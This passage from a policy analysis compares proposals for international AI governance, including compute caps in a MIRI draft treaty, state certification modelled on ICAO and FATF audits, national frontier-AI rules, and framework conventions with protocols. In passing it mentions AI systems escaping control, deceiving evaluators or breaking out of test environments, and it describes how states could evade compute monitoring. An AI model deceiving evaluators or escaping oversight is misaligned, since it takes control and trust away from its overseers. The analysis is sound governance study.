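Dividing 10²² by that rate gives 1.25 million seconds (about two weeks), and dividing 10²⁴ gives 125 million seconds (about four years). Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast. On either assumption, the owner of an undeclared cluster could reach the monitored level fairly quickly, but a forbidden run would be impractical.

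There are two ways around this limit, which is why the draft also covers research. First, someone could link several small clusters. Using the 8-bit figures, ten clusters linked with no loss of efficiency would finish a forbidden run in about 73 days. Second, researchers could find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take a ninth as much in two years, and 16 chips could train it in 81 days. In four years, the same chips could train it in nine days.

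The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on designing or making more powerful AI chips. States would sort this research into work they monitor and work they prohibit, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited kind. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and inspectors would track where people with the relevant skills work.

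A Coalition Technical Body would run the system. It would keep a list of permitted training methods, approve every planned transfer of AI chips, and order a pause when a monitored training run showed worrying abilities. If it could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. In an emergency, its director could change the thresholds for 30 days. An Executive Council would oversee the technical body and could veto its decisions. The council would decide by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China.

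Every run above 10²² FLOP, in any member state, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. An Indian company training a language model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would need 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is about a month's work for 16 chips, based on the 8-bit figures. Unless the project fell under an exemption, the company would have to report its code and data to the technical body, and either an American or a Chinese inspector could refuse permission.

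The two leading powers keep much more of their own authority. Amendments need only the Council's agreement, and other members can only make recommendations. Challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, also need the Council's consensus, so either of its two founding members could block an inspection of itself. This seriously weakens detection, although permanent monitoring of declared sites and each side's own intelligence would partly compensate.

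The draft is stronger on coverage and cost. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that even a joint American and Chinese halt might hold for only a couple of years without wider enforcement. They therefore want controls everywhere, with sanctions, cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against any state that continues development. A state that never joined would be coerced without its consent, which sovereignty-respecting designs are supposed to avoid.

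They defend the wide controls by arguing that less demanding plans would fail. Much of this argument depends on their view that superintelligence could arrive soon and that nobody could reliably control it. Someone who expects tests to reveal danger in time could accept a higher cap and drop the research ban, but would then rely on the same immature evaluations as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

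| Proposal | What triggers the limit | Who judges | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | An ability or action on the list of five | National regulators, with an international audit of their rules | National regulators; loss of market access |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | A forbidden use or behaviour, still to be defined | National regulators, with an international verification body | National governments under a treaty |
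| Scholefield and colleagues | Unacceptable risk in a model above a compute threshold | AI safety institutes | The states in the treaty |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, undeclared chips, restricted research | Technical body; US and Chinese inspectors; Executive Council | Member states, by force if necessary |

### Does a shorter list cost less sovereignty?

Limiting an agreement to catastrophic risks may leave negotiators with the hardest subject, because states guard security matters more closely than anything else. Such an agreement would concern military laboratories, intelligence data centres and the most valuable secrets of a country's leading companies. The number of subjects in a treaty is therefore a poor guide to how much states must give up. A treaty on labelling AI-generated advertisements, safety standards for toys and the wording of privacy notices would cover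 three subjects without raising concerns in defence ministries.

Defenders of narrow scope can reply that states have often accepted limits in this field, because a rival's restraint matters most where the rival is most dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite the hundreds of on-site inspections in the first years of the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms. They also propose less intrusive checks for sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners, though they concede that unequal treatment might look unfair.

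Limiting an agreement to catastrophic risks protects domestic choices, which matters a lot to a government that fears foreign judgement of its censorship or business regulation. But it does not help governments keep secrets, which may be the larger concern for the United States and China.

### Do rivals share the interest?

A pathogen or a stolen model can cross a border, and so could an AI system that had escaped control. Rivals therefore share an interest in avoiding such a disaster, but whether they share an interest in a limit meant to prevent it depends on what the forbidden act would offer them. A government gains nothing when terrorists learn to make a nerve agent, so it gives up little by agreeing to prevent that. Nobody wants to lose control of an AI system either, but governments may badly want the powerful system that carries the risk, and each may believe that its own engineers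 are careful enough.

Cyberattacks are even harder to address, because states want AI systems that can carry them out. The IDAIS wording would ban any AI system that could autonomously carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack, including one an intelligence agency had built for its own use. The Global Call's example would ban only the "uncontrolled release" of such systems, so governments could keep theirs. More states could sign the Global Call's version, but it would restrain them less.

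Governments and researchers also disagree about what counts as catastrophic. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. In a 2023 survey of researchers they cite, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most put the chance lower. The Global Call's organisers answer that the same six areas of risk came up independently at each of their workshops. This is only mildly encouraging, because people who attend a workshop on red lines already favour them, and it is much easier to agree on a list of risk areas than on a threshold.

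Governments can accept the same limit for different reasons. One that fears terrorists and one that fears losing control of AI could both want developers to guard their models and declare large training runs. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about a halt to AI development, which they say would also reduce unemployment and misuse. The argument is weaker for a halt, because one lasting decades would be so expensive that few governments would accept it to reduce these lesser dangers.

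### Can states separate the dangerous part?

Chemical weapons inspectors can look for particular substances, but AI inspectors would have nothing so distinct to look for. The same general-purpose model, running on the same kind of chips, may write hospital software, find security holes in a power grid and answer questions about viruses. Critics conclude that an agreement on catastrophic AI risks would have to cover AI in general.

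Separating models by compute is the most practical response, since inspectors can count chips and estimate how much training they allow. But compute is only a rough measure of danger, because a small model trained on the right data may be dangerous while a large one is harmless. Separating models by ability would be more accurate, and Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* includes a proposal that developers show their own national authorities that a system will not cross the red lines. That approach, however, would again depend entirely on the evaluations.

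Scher and colleagues also separate the training of new models from the use of old ones, so that hospitals and businesses could keep the AI they already have. This works only until a model exists that is dangerous to run. States then have to supervise use as well as training, which reaches into ordinary commerce and private life. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that the models of the time did not clearly require such supervision. AI has advanced a good deal since then, so the opportunity for an agreement limited to training has shrunk and may be gone.

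### The priorities a narrow agreement leaves out

For many governments, the most urgent AI problem is a lack of AI capacity. In more than 1,500 written submissions made in the six months before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The ranking covers governments in general, so it is only indirect evidence about developing countries, but it fits their demands for access to chips and skills.

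One reply is that the agreement doesn't have to satisfy everyone while few states can train the most capable models, but more states will be able to as the necessary compute falls. Another is to offer access as a reward for joining. Under MIRI's draft, members may buy AI chips for monitored use, while exports to non-members are refused by default. A government that resents the Non-Proliferation Treaty would see this as the same bargain with a harsher penalty for staying out, and one that also gives Washington and Beijing approval over its research projects.

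NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) makes a more generous proposal, which combines a common framework for evaluating frontier AI with one for capacity and access, and adds four other outcomes. Adding subjects brings back some of the bargaining that a narrow agreement was meant to avoid. But it affects sovereignty less than it appears to, because a promise of computing time or training places need not give foreigners any say over the recipient's laws. Suppliers would bear most of the cost, above all the United States, whose government has shown little enthusiasm for paying it.

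## National implementation of shared standards

Even a short list of forbidden acts must be enforced in each country, and most proposals for such lists give that job to national regulators. They follow the principle of subsidiarity, under which states decide together only where they cannot achieve the aim separately. Countries would share a standard for frontier AI because a model that one country considers safe may cause harm in another. Each country would implement the standard through its own law, regulator and penalties.

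Subsidiarity binds states to a shared standard but lets each decide how to meet it, while voluntarism, as in ASEAN's guide to AI governance, lets each state adopt as much of the standard as it likes. A European Union directive binds every member state to a result and leaves the form and methods to national authorities. A government that misses the result has broken the law, and the European Commission can take it to court. States that refuse to share a court need another way to check whether each regulator is doing its job, and another consequence when one isn't.

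### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify that a state regulates AI properly, and would leave that state to regulate companies and their models.

The IAIO would write the standard together with national regulators and companies. In one version that Trager and colleagues sketch, each state would have to license the development of models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Before training, a developer would tell its national regulator which data, hardware and procedures it planned to use. Data-centre operators would account for every chip they bought and turn away unlicensed customers. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training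 at the same threshold rather than require a licence.

Each state would then enact the standard in its own law, and the IAIO would audit the state to check that the law matches the standard and that the regulator can reliably enforce it. A country with too few experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but the country would still impose any penalties itself.

A certified state would gain access to markets. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could also refuse to export chips to those jurisdictions. In the strictest version, a state must write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Governments are usually slow to punish a violator because each would rather let others bear the cost. The strictest version makes punishment the default, so a government that wants to spare a violator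 has to get the rules changed. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a few large markets could set off further exits.

The import ban would be hard to apply. A car maker's supplier may have used a foreign model to write the software for a brake, and customs officers could not tell by inspecting the brake. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are even harder to trace. Most of the pressure would therefore probably come from blocking foreign AI services and withholding chips.

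Trager and colleagues' design would require leading AI states to give up relatively little sovereignty, because their own officials would examine the companies' secrets and the IAIO would examine the officials' work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls for more delegation, since it would harmonise national rules through an agency that also carries out monitoring and inspections.

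### How aviation audits work

The IAIO borrows much of its procedure from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. ICAO audits governments' aviation authorities and does not directly audit airlines or airports, as ICAO explains in its guide to the programme. Its auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. The questions cover eight elements of oversight, which range from having an aviation law to resolving the safety problems that inspectors find. A state's score is

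satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100,

so a state with 490 satisfactory answers to 700 applicable questions scores 70%.

Each unsatisfactory answer produces a finding, which stays open until the state corrects the fault and ICAO verifies the evidence. Between audits, ICAO can demand information that the state has agreed to provide. If a government lets an operator work below minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk, ICAO declares a Significant Safety Concern and sends the details to every member state. Anyone can compare states' scores on ICAO's *USOAP Results* page.

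The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has no power to ground an airline, so other states impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO standards, and it can bar airlines from countries whose authorities don't. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's safety rating, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding services to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and strengthened its regulator, and the FAA restored the rating in September 2023.

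ICAO's audits appear to improve oversight slowly and unevenly. The average score of 159 states rose from 62.5% to 68.7% between 2014 and 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. In repeat audits, 50 results rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15. States scored highest on basic legislation, at 78%, and lowest on resolving known safety problems, at 57%, only two points higher than a decade earlier. Audits seem better at getting governments to pass laws and train staff than at getting them to confront operators, and an AI agreement would depend heavily on governments confronting operators.

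The schedule would also be too slow for AI. ICAO audited Nigeria in August and September 2023 and gave it 70.12% (allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026)). A follow-up mission in April 2026 raised the score to 91.45% (LogistAfrica's *Nigeria*). The improvement was impressive but took more than two and a half years, long enough for a company to train several generations of models. In 2025, ICAO carried out 20 audits and other activities and postponed seven (ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026)). An AI body would have far fewer important states to audit and could keep staff in them permanently, but it would need continuous reporting as well as visits.

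### Whether a grey list changes behaviour

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the Group of 7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, also evaluates states. Experts from other countries check a government's laws against 40 recommendations. They then visit the country and judge whether its system achieves 11 outcomes, such as successful prosecutions. A government with poor results usually has about a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF can put the country on its grey list, which means increased monitoring under an agreed plan with deadlines. The FATF puts the most serious cases on a black list and asks its members to take stronger measures against them.

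Being on the grey list of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is expensive because banks treat business with a listed country as riskier. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of gross domestic product. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listing made states quicker to criminalise terrorist financing in line with the FATF's standard. These findings are decent evidence that the list changes laws, at least in countries that need foreign capital.

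The evidence on enforcement is weaker. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but note that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess. The FATF's 2022 review found that about half of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, but only 9% were effective in practice. An auditor of AI standards who only counted statutes would likewise overstate how well countries enforce them.

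The grey list has also fallen mainly on countries with little power to retaliate. The United States has never been on it. In 2016, FATF assessors gave the country the lowest possible rating on the transparency of company ownership, but its other results were good enough to keep it off the list. An AI certification scheme would have to work on the United States and China above all, and most states would be very reluctant to cut off trade with either. These precedents are encouraging evidence that a scheme could meet the test of sufficient cost for a country like Nigeria or Mexico, but they provide little evidence about a superpower.

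### Three layers of rules

Certification requires states to agree on what belongs in the common standard. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, Stauffacher (2026) sorts AI questions into three layers by who should decide them.

Layer 1 is a binding agreement on extreme risks that cross borders, namely loss of control over frontier systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. It would cover only models trained with compute above a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also show abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Layer 2 is voluntary technical cooperation, such as common testing methods and incident-report formats. Layer 3 leaves everything else to each country, including content rules, data policy and industrial strategy.

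Stauffacher takes his model from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on extra capital requirements and closer supervision for banks whose failure would endanger the global system, and left most other banking rules to each country. The precedent suits subsidiarity even better than he claims, because the international standards for these banks have no legal force until national authorities write them into law. It suits a binding layer less well, since both the United States and the European Union have missed agreed dates for parts of the latest global package of bank rules.

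Whether a model falls under Layer 1 depends partly on its abilities, which have to be tested, but common testing methods belong to Layer 2, where no state has to adopt them. Two governments could therefore test the same model differently and disagree about whether the binding rules apply. The requirement that a model go "well beyond the prior state of the art" creates another gap, because a company that only matched another company's dangerous model might not be covered. The binding rules would need to include a minimum set of tests and cover any model that reaches a dangerous ability, even if other models already have it.

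Stauffacher proposes that the UN's new scientific panel review the threshold. Since the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, governments would have to adopt its advice themselves or give it a new mandate. The paper also doesn't say who would check compliance with Layer 1 or what a violator would lose, so Layer 1 would be binding only in its legal form.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the best existing venue for common tests. Ten members founded it in November 2024, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. It has since changed its name to emphasise measurement and evaluation instead of safety. In an early exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results considerably. This work is useful for a future treaty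 because a regulator cannot rely on a foreign test result without knowing how the tester produced it. But most of the institutes need companies' consent to test unreleased models, and they cannot stop a release.

Layer 2 would also include mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's tests or certificates. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI governance, gives a country credit for this if its accreditation body has joined a general recognition arrangement or if it has signed an AI cooperation agreement with another country. A country can meet both conditions without deciding whether to accept another country's tests of a frontier model.

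### The national rules that exist already

China, the European Union and California have binding rules that could implement part of a common standard. These rules apply to different models at different times.

China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services cover companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that these companies may have to complete a security assessment and file details with regulators before launch. Regulators can also examine the training data and algorithms. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 deals more directly with the dangers that a treaty would address, including models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. It recommends that developers validate safety during training. But the framework is guidance from a standards committee,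 and companies are not legally required to follow it.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate the models, protect them against theft, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test models itself and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has moved supervision of these models from its member states to the Commission, in effect judging that national regulators could not do the job separately.

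The United States has no comparable federal law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and explain how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. It includes promises of internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

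Embedded evaluators would go further than any of these rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with continuing access to training. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Zhao points out that Chinese regulators may inspect data and algorithms, but Chinese rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role of this kind.

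| System | When it applies | Who examines the model | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese interim measures | Public service in mainland China | Company and regulators | Binding |
| Chinese Framework 3.0 | Development and use, as guidance | Mainly the developer | None |
| EU AI Act | Model on the EU market; systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Provider; Commission may test | Binding |
| California law | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Developer, with any assessors it chooses | Binding |
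| White House Accord | Company has signed | Company and outside auditor | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Company has agreed | Evaluator inside the company | None yet |

The three binding systems overlap most at public release, when a developer has to assess or disclose risks. Even then, meeting one system's requirements does little to show that a developer meets another's. A Chinese filing partly covers content and data handling, while California's law covers catastrophic harm. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties but falls below California's threshold.

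The largest gap concerns models that a company never releases. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses it only to speed up its own research. China's interim measures would not apply, because the company offers no public service. European law would probably not apply either, because the model stays off the market and out of any product. California's law would apply, since it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the state would be relying on the company's own account, whereas an evaluator inside the company could see what the model does. A common standard that began at training, like the one from Trager and colleagues, would require new law in all three places.

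Penalties differ as much as duties. For a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. The design lets each jurisdiction set its own penalties, but if one jurisdiction's penalties are too small to deter companies, they have a reason to keep their riskiest work there. The standard would have to set a minimum penalty or, better, require every regulator to have the power to stop a training run.

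A change of government can undo national rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. His administration has since sought to override state AI laws. A statute would be harder to abandon than an executive order or an accord if it had a budget, a staffed regulator and trade that depended on certification. With certification, governments would at least know when another had repealed its rules.

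### A regulator that protects its champion

Suppose a state's regulator approves a model from the country's leading AI company after superficial tests. The government has a strong motive to allow this, since the company brings in revenue and military advantage. Its laws match the international standard and its files are in order, so the IAIO's auditors, who have never seen the model, renew the certificate.

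International audits of a country's aviation oversight can miss flaws in a particular aircraft. American oversight scored well above the world average in ICAO audits, yet in 2017 the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. A flight-control system that the FAA had not fully understood contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

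Defenders of certification can point out that China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and the European regulator did so a day later, both before the FAA. European officials then did their own review before letting it fly again. No international body had to decertify the United States, because each state had kept the right to reject an American certificate. Trager and colleagues likewise allow for states to run their own checks on AI alongside the IAIO's. A government that doubted a foreign regulator could test a model itself before allowing it on the market, so a company hoping to sell abroad would have reason to want a regulator that other governments trust.

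This reply works for products that companies sell abroad, but not for a model that stays inside the company. Foreign regulators may also act late, as they did with the 737 MAX, which had crashed twice before they acted. Without a further check, the design is much better at detecting a missing regulator than one captured by the companies it oversees. To catch leniency earlier, the IAIO could choose a few licences at random and have evaluators from another country repeat the tests on the company's premises. States would then lose some of the secrecy that made certification attractive to them.

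### A laboratory that no civil regulator may enter

A state laboratory that trains models in secret would escape certification. Trager and colleagues limit their scheme to civilian AI and exclude systems that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports comparable ones in multiple jurisdictions. The study leaves defence rules out of its counts because governments often do not publish them, so a researcher cannot tell whether a rule is unpublished or does not exist, and neither could a foreign auditor.

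Trager and colleagues defend excluding military AI because private companies do most frontier development, because they expect the serious risks to appear in those companies first, and because an agreement on military AI would take much longer. The convention that created ICAO likewise does not apply to military aircraft. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a better military jet does not make airliners less safe, whereas a secret laboratory could build the very system that civilian companies had agreed not to build. Such a laboratory would also give rivals a reason to suspect that the civilian limits were meant to slow them down.

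The civil system could still reveal something about such a laboratory. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO might track who owns AI chips and where they are. If suppliers had delivered a million chips to a country and its licensed data centres accounted for 850,000, other states would know that 150,000 were elsewhere. If those were Nvidia H100s running at half capacity, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 days. But the proposal makes registration optional, smuggled or domestically made chips might never be counted, and the state could truthfully reply that its armed forces are exempt.

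A better option is to keep the common standard but change who enforces it. Several countries already have separate safety regulators for military nuclear work, staffed by people with security clearance. A government could create one for its AI laboratories, with the power to stop a training run and no duty to share its findings with other countries. This would lower the risk of an accident, which the government has its own reasons to prevent, but it would not reassure a rival country, which would have to trust what one part of that government said about another.

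The exemption may also extend to companies. A government that wanted to protect a favored company could put its most advanced project under military authority, which would remove the project from the IAIO's scope without breaching the agreement. To prevent this, the parties would have to apply the limits to every developer, whoever owns it, and accept some way of checking state laboratories that does not depend on the state's own regulator.

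## A framework convention with optional protocols

A training limit that covered every developer, including state laboratories, could take years to negotiate. A framework convention lets governments start with a treaty that sets aims, principles and institutions, and leave most specific duties to later treaties called protocols. An optional protocol binds only the states that separately join it, so a government can accept the convention and refuse any protocol it dislikes. That freedom makes the design attractive to governments that guard their sovereignty, but it also means the leading AI states could join the convention and stay out of a protocol that limits training.

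### From signature to a protocol in force

The process usually has five steps:

1. Negotiators agree on the convention's text, and states sign it. A signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but the treaty's duties don't bind it yet.
2. Each state ratifies the convention, often after a vote in its legislature.
3. Once enough states have ratified, the convention enters into force among them, and their representatives begin to meet as a conference of the parties.
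4. The parties negotiate a protocol, which each of them may sign and ratify or ignore. In most cases, only parties to the convention may join.
5. The protocol enters into force among the states that have ratified it, once they meet the conditions it sets.

Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* contrasts this process with the more traditional one, in which states write a separate treaty for each problem and provide for no further agreements. The duties in a framework convention are binding even while vague, but a state can satisfy a vague duty in many ways.

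Protocols are only one of the ways parties change or limit their duties. The others differ mainly in whether a state can refuse the change.

| Tool | What it does | Can a state refuse it? | Example in an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Adds a new treaty under the convention | Yes, by not joining | A cap on training compute |
| Annex | Holds technical details | Not separately, if it is part of the original treaty | Rules for counting compute |
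| Amendment | Changes the treaty's text | Usually, by not ratifying | Extending the cap to research |
| Adjustment | Changes a figure that the treaty allows the parties to change | No | Lowering the cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Reservation | Excludes or alters a duty for one state when it joins | The treaty may forbid reservations | One state's exclusion of its military laboratories |
| Opt-out | Lets a party reject a later change by a deadline | It is itself a refusal | Rejecting a new test within six months |

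Adjustments restrict sovereignty the most, because they can impose a stricter duty on a party that voted against it. They are also the fastest way to update a limit.

### The ozone treaties

The ozone treaties are the strongest precedent for this design. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and sprays, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In March 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research, information exchange and "appropriate measures" but did not limit any chemicals. In September 1987, a year before the convention entered into force, they adopted the Montreal Protocol. It required parties to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it over about a decade. They also had to freeze their consumption of three halons, which are used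 to fight fires.

The protocol could enter into force only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. This prevented the limits from binding only small consumers. Enough states ratified in time for the protocol to take effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed.

The parties soon decided that halving CFC consumption was not enough. In 1990 they agreed to phase the original CFCs out by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Both changes were adjustments, so they took effect within a year and no legislature had to ratify them. The parties have made their adjustments by consensus, but the rules allow a vote if consensus fails. Originally, an adjustment needed a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. In 1990 the parties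 agreed to replace the consumption test with separate majorities of developed and developing countries. India and Brazil would probably ask for something similar in an AI treaty.

Adjustments can tighten limits on chemicals that the Montreal Protocol already covers, but adding new chemicals requires an amendment. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, for example, covers a group of gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. It entered into force in 2019 and binds only the states that have ratified it.

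The Montreal Protocol's trade rules penalized countries that stayed outside it. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and later exports to them as well. In 1993, most parties also had to stop importing certain products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party could avoid these bans by showing that it complied with the protocol's limits. The parties also had to consider banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but they decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose for goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions would run into the same difficulty.

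Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to help them pay. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had promised money. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, also joined in 1992, apparently in part because of the trade rules.

Every member of the United Nations is now a party to the Montreal Protocol. The parties have eliminated about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, and the 2022 scientific assessment under the protocol projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The protocol has been less successful at detecting violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions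 fell after China acted against illegal producers, but by then the violation had lasted several years. Scientists found it because CFCs collect in air that anyone can sample, but a secret AI training run leaves no comparable evidence.

The ozone limits also became easier to accept as chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs and so stood to profit from the phase-out. An AI company that gave up its most capable model would probably have nothing equivalent to sell.

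### The slower course of the tobacco convention

States adopted the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003, and it entered into force in February 2005 after 40 ratifications. It mixes flexible and precise duties. Parties may choose their tax policies, for example, but health warnings must cover at least 30% of the main surfaces of a cigarette packet. States could therefore begin some reforms before they had a protocol.

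Negotiations on the first protocol, which deals with smuggling, began in 2008 and ended in November 2012. The protocol entered into force in September 2018, also after 40 ratifications. Fewer than half of the convention's more than 180 parties have joined it. China, the largest cigarette producer, signed in 2013 but had not ratified it a decade later. The protocol did not require large producers to ratify before it could enter into force.

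| Step | Ozone | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|
| From adopting the convention to its entry into force | 3.5 years | 1.8 years |
| From adopting the convention to adopting the protocol | 2.5 years | 9.5 years |
| From adopting the protocol to its entry into force | 1.3 years | 5.9 years |
| From adopting the convention to a protocol in force | About 4 years | About 15 years |

The delay in the tobacco case looks more typical. Villalobos and Maas note that major agreements under the climate and biodiversity conventions entered into force 10 to 22 years after the conventions did.

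### Two proposals for AI

Villalobos and Maas worry that without a common framework, AI law will split in two. The United States and its allies might write a light treaty on model safety, while China led a rival one that promised developing countries a share of the benefits. A framework convention could keep both groups in one system by starting with broad duties on safety and on sharing benefits. It would also let states postpone detailed rules until they understood the technology better. A single detailed treaty might lock in early mistakes, because treaties with many parties are hard to amend.

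Villalobos and Maas nevertheless think an ordinary framework convention would probably be too weak. Governments could treat its vague duties as the most they had to do, or ratify the convention and then refuse every protocol. The convention could also make AI seem regulated when it wasn't, displacing better solutions. They cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück's argument that the need for a framework convention is a sign of political stalemate, so negotiations on the protocols are likely to be long and difficult too.

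One proposal is a hybrid convention that would cover most international AI questions in general terms but set precise duties where states already agree. It cites the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which regulated shipments in detail and left liability to a later protocol. An AI convention might prohibit advanced systems that could plan far ahead, might be misaligned (pursue goals their developers did not intend), or would be very easy to misuse. An international institution would verify compliance from the start. If that proved politically impossible, the convention would set up a basic system that the conference of the parties could strengthen without a protocol. The convention would also list protocols that the parties had to negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates, and make access to markets or AI benefits depend on compliance.

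The weak point is the claim that states already agree. As evidence, Villalobos and Maas cite General Assembly resolutions in which states endorsed AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy", and a growing view that some types of AI should be off limits. Governments can endorse both and still disagree about any particular model. A ban on systems that plan far ahead would be especially hard to agree on now that companies sell AI agents to carry out long tasks. An obligation to negotiate also doesn't guarantee a result, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of disarmament talks has shown.

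Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, leave the strict duties to a protocol. Their convention would set out aims and principles and create a conference of the parties. One principle is that joint action should be strong enough to work but should infringe state sovereignty as little as possible. They illustrate the design with nine possible protocols:

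- three on benefits, covering access to AI, global public goods and the sharing of economic gains
- four on risks, covering public safety, concentrated power, manipulation and military use
- two on collective choices, covering decisions about future AI and public reflection on general or sentient AI.

This structure lets states deal with urgent subjects first, without waiting for agreement on the rest. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would begin with public safety, because the harm could be catastrophic, it could come within a few years, and all societies want to avoid it. Their safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems with negligible global risk would need no common rules. Those with manageable risk would need a licence, which national regulators could issue under a common standard. Only an international laboratory could develop systems with higher but tolerable risk, and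 nobody could develop systems with unacceptable risk.

The safety protocol would require far more delegation than the convention. A political council would set the risk thresholds, an agency would monitor and enforce the rules, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. States would also give up national development of the most powerful systems that the protocol permitted. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that a core group could join first, but they want the protocol to apply universally in the end, so the right to refuse it is meant to be temporary.

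They concede that the plan needs arguably unprecedented cooperation, that much of the technology for monitoring compute is not ready, and that they have not settled how to persuade states to accept the limits or how to enforce them. Methods for assessing the risk of a model are also immature. Nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 a year, which engineers can estimate from a reactor's design and the failure rates of its parts. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for an AI model. When scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would use the most cautious reasonable estimate. This is sensible for safety, but it would move many disputed models into the tiers where states give up the most control.

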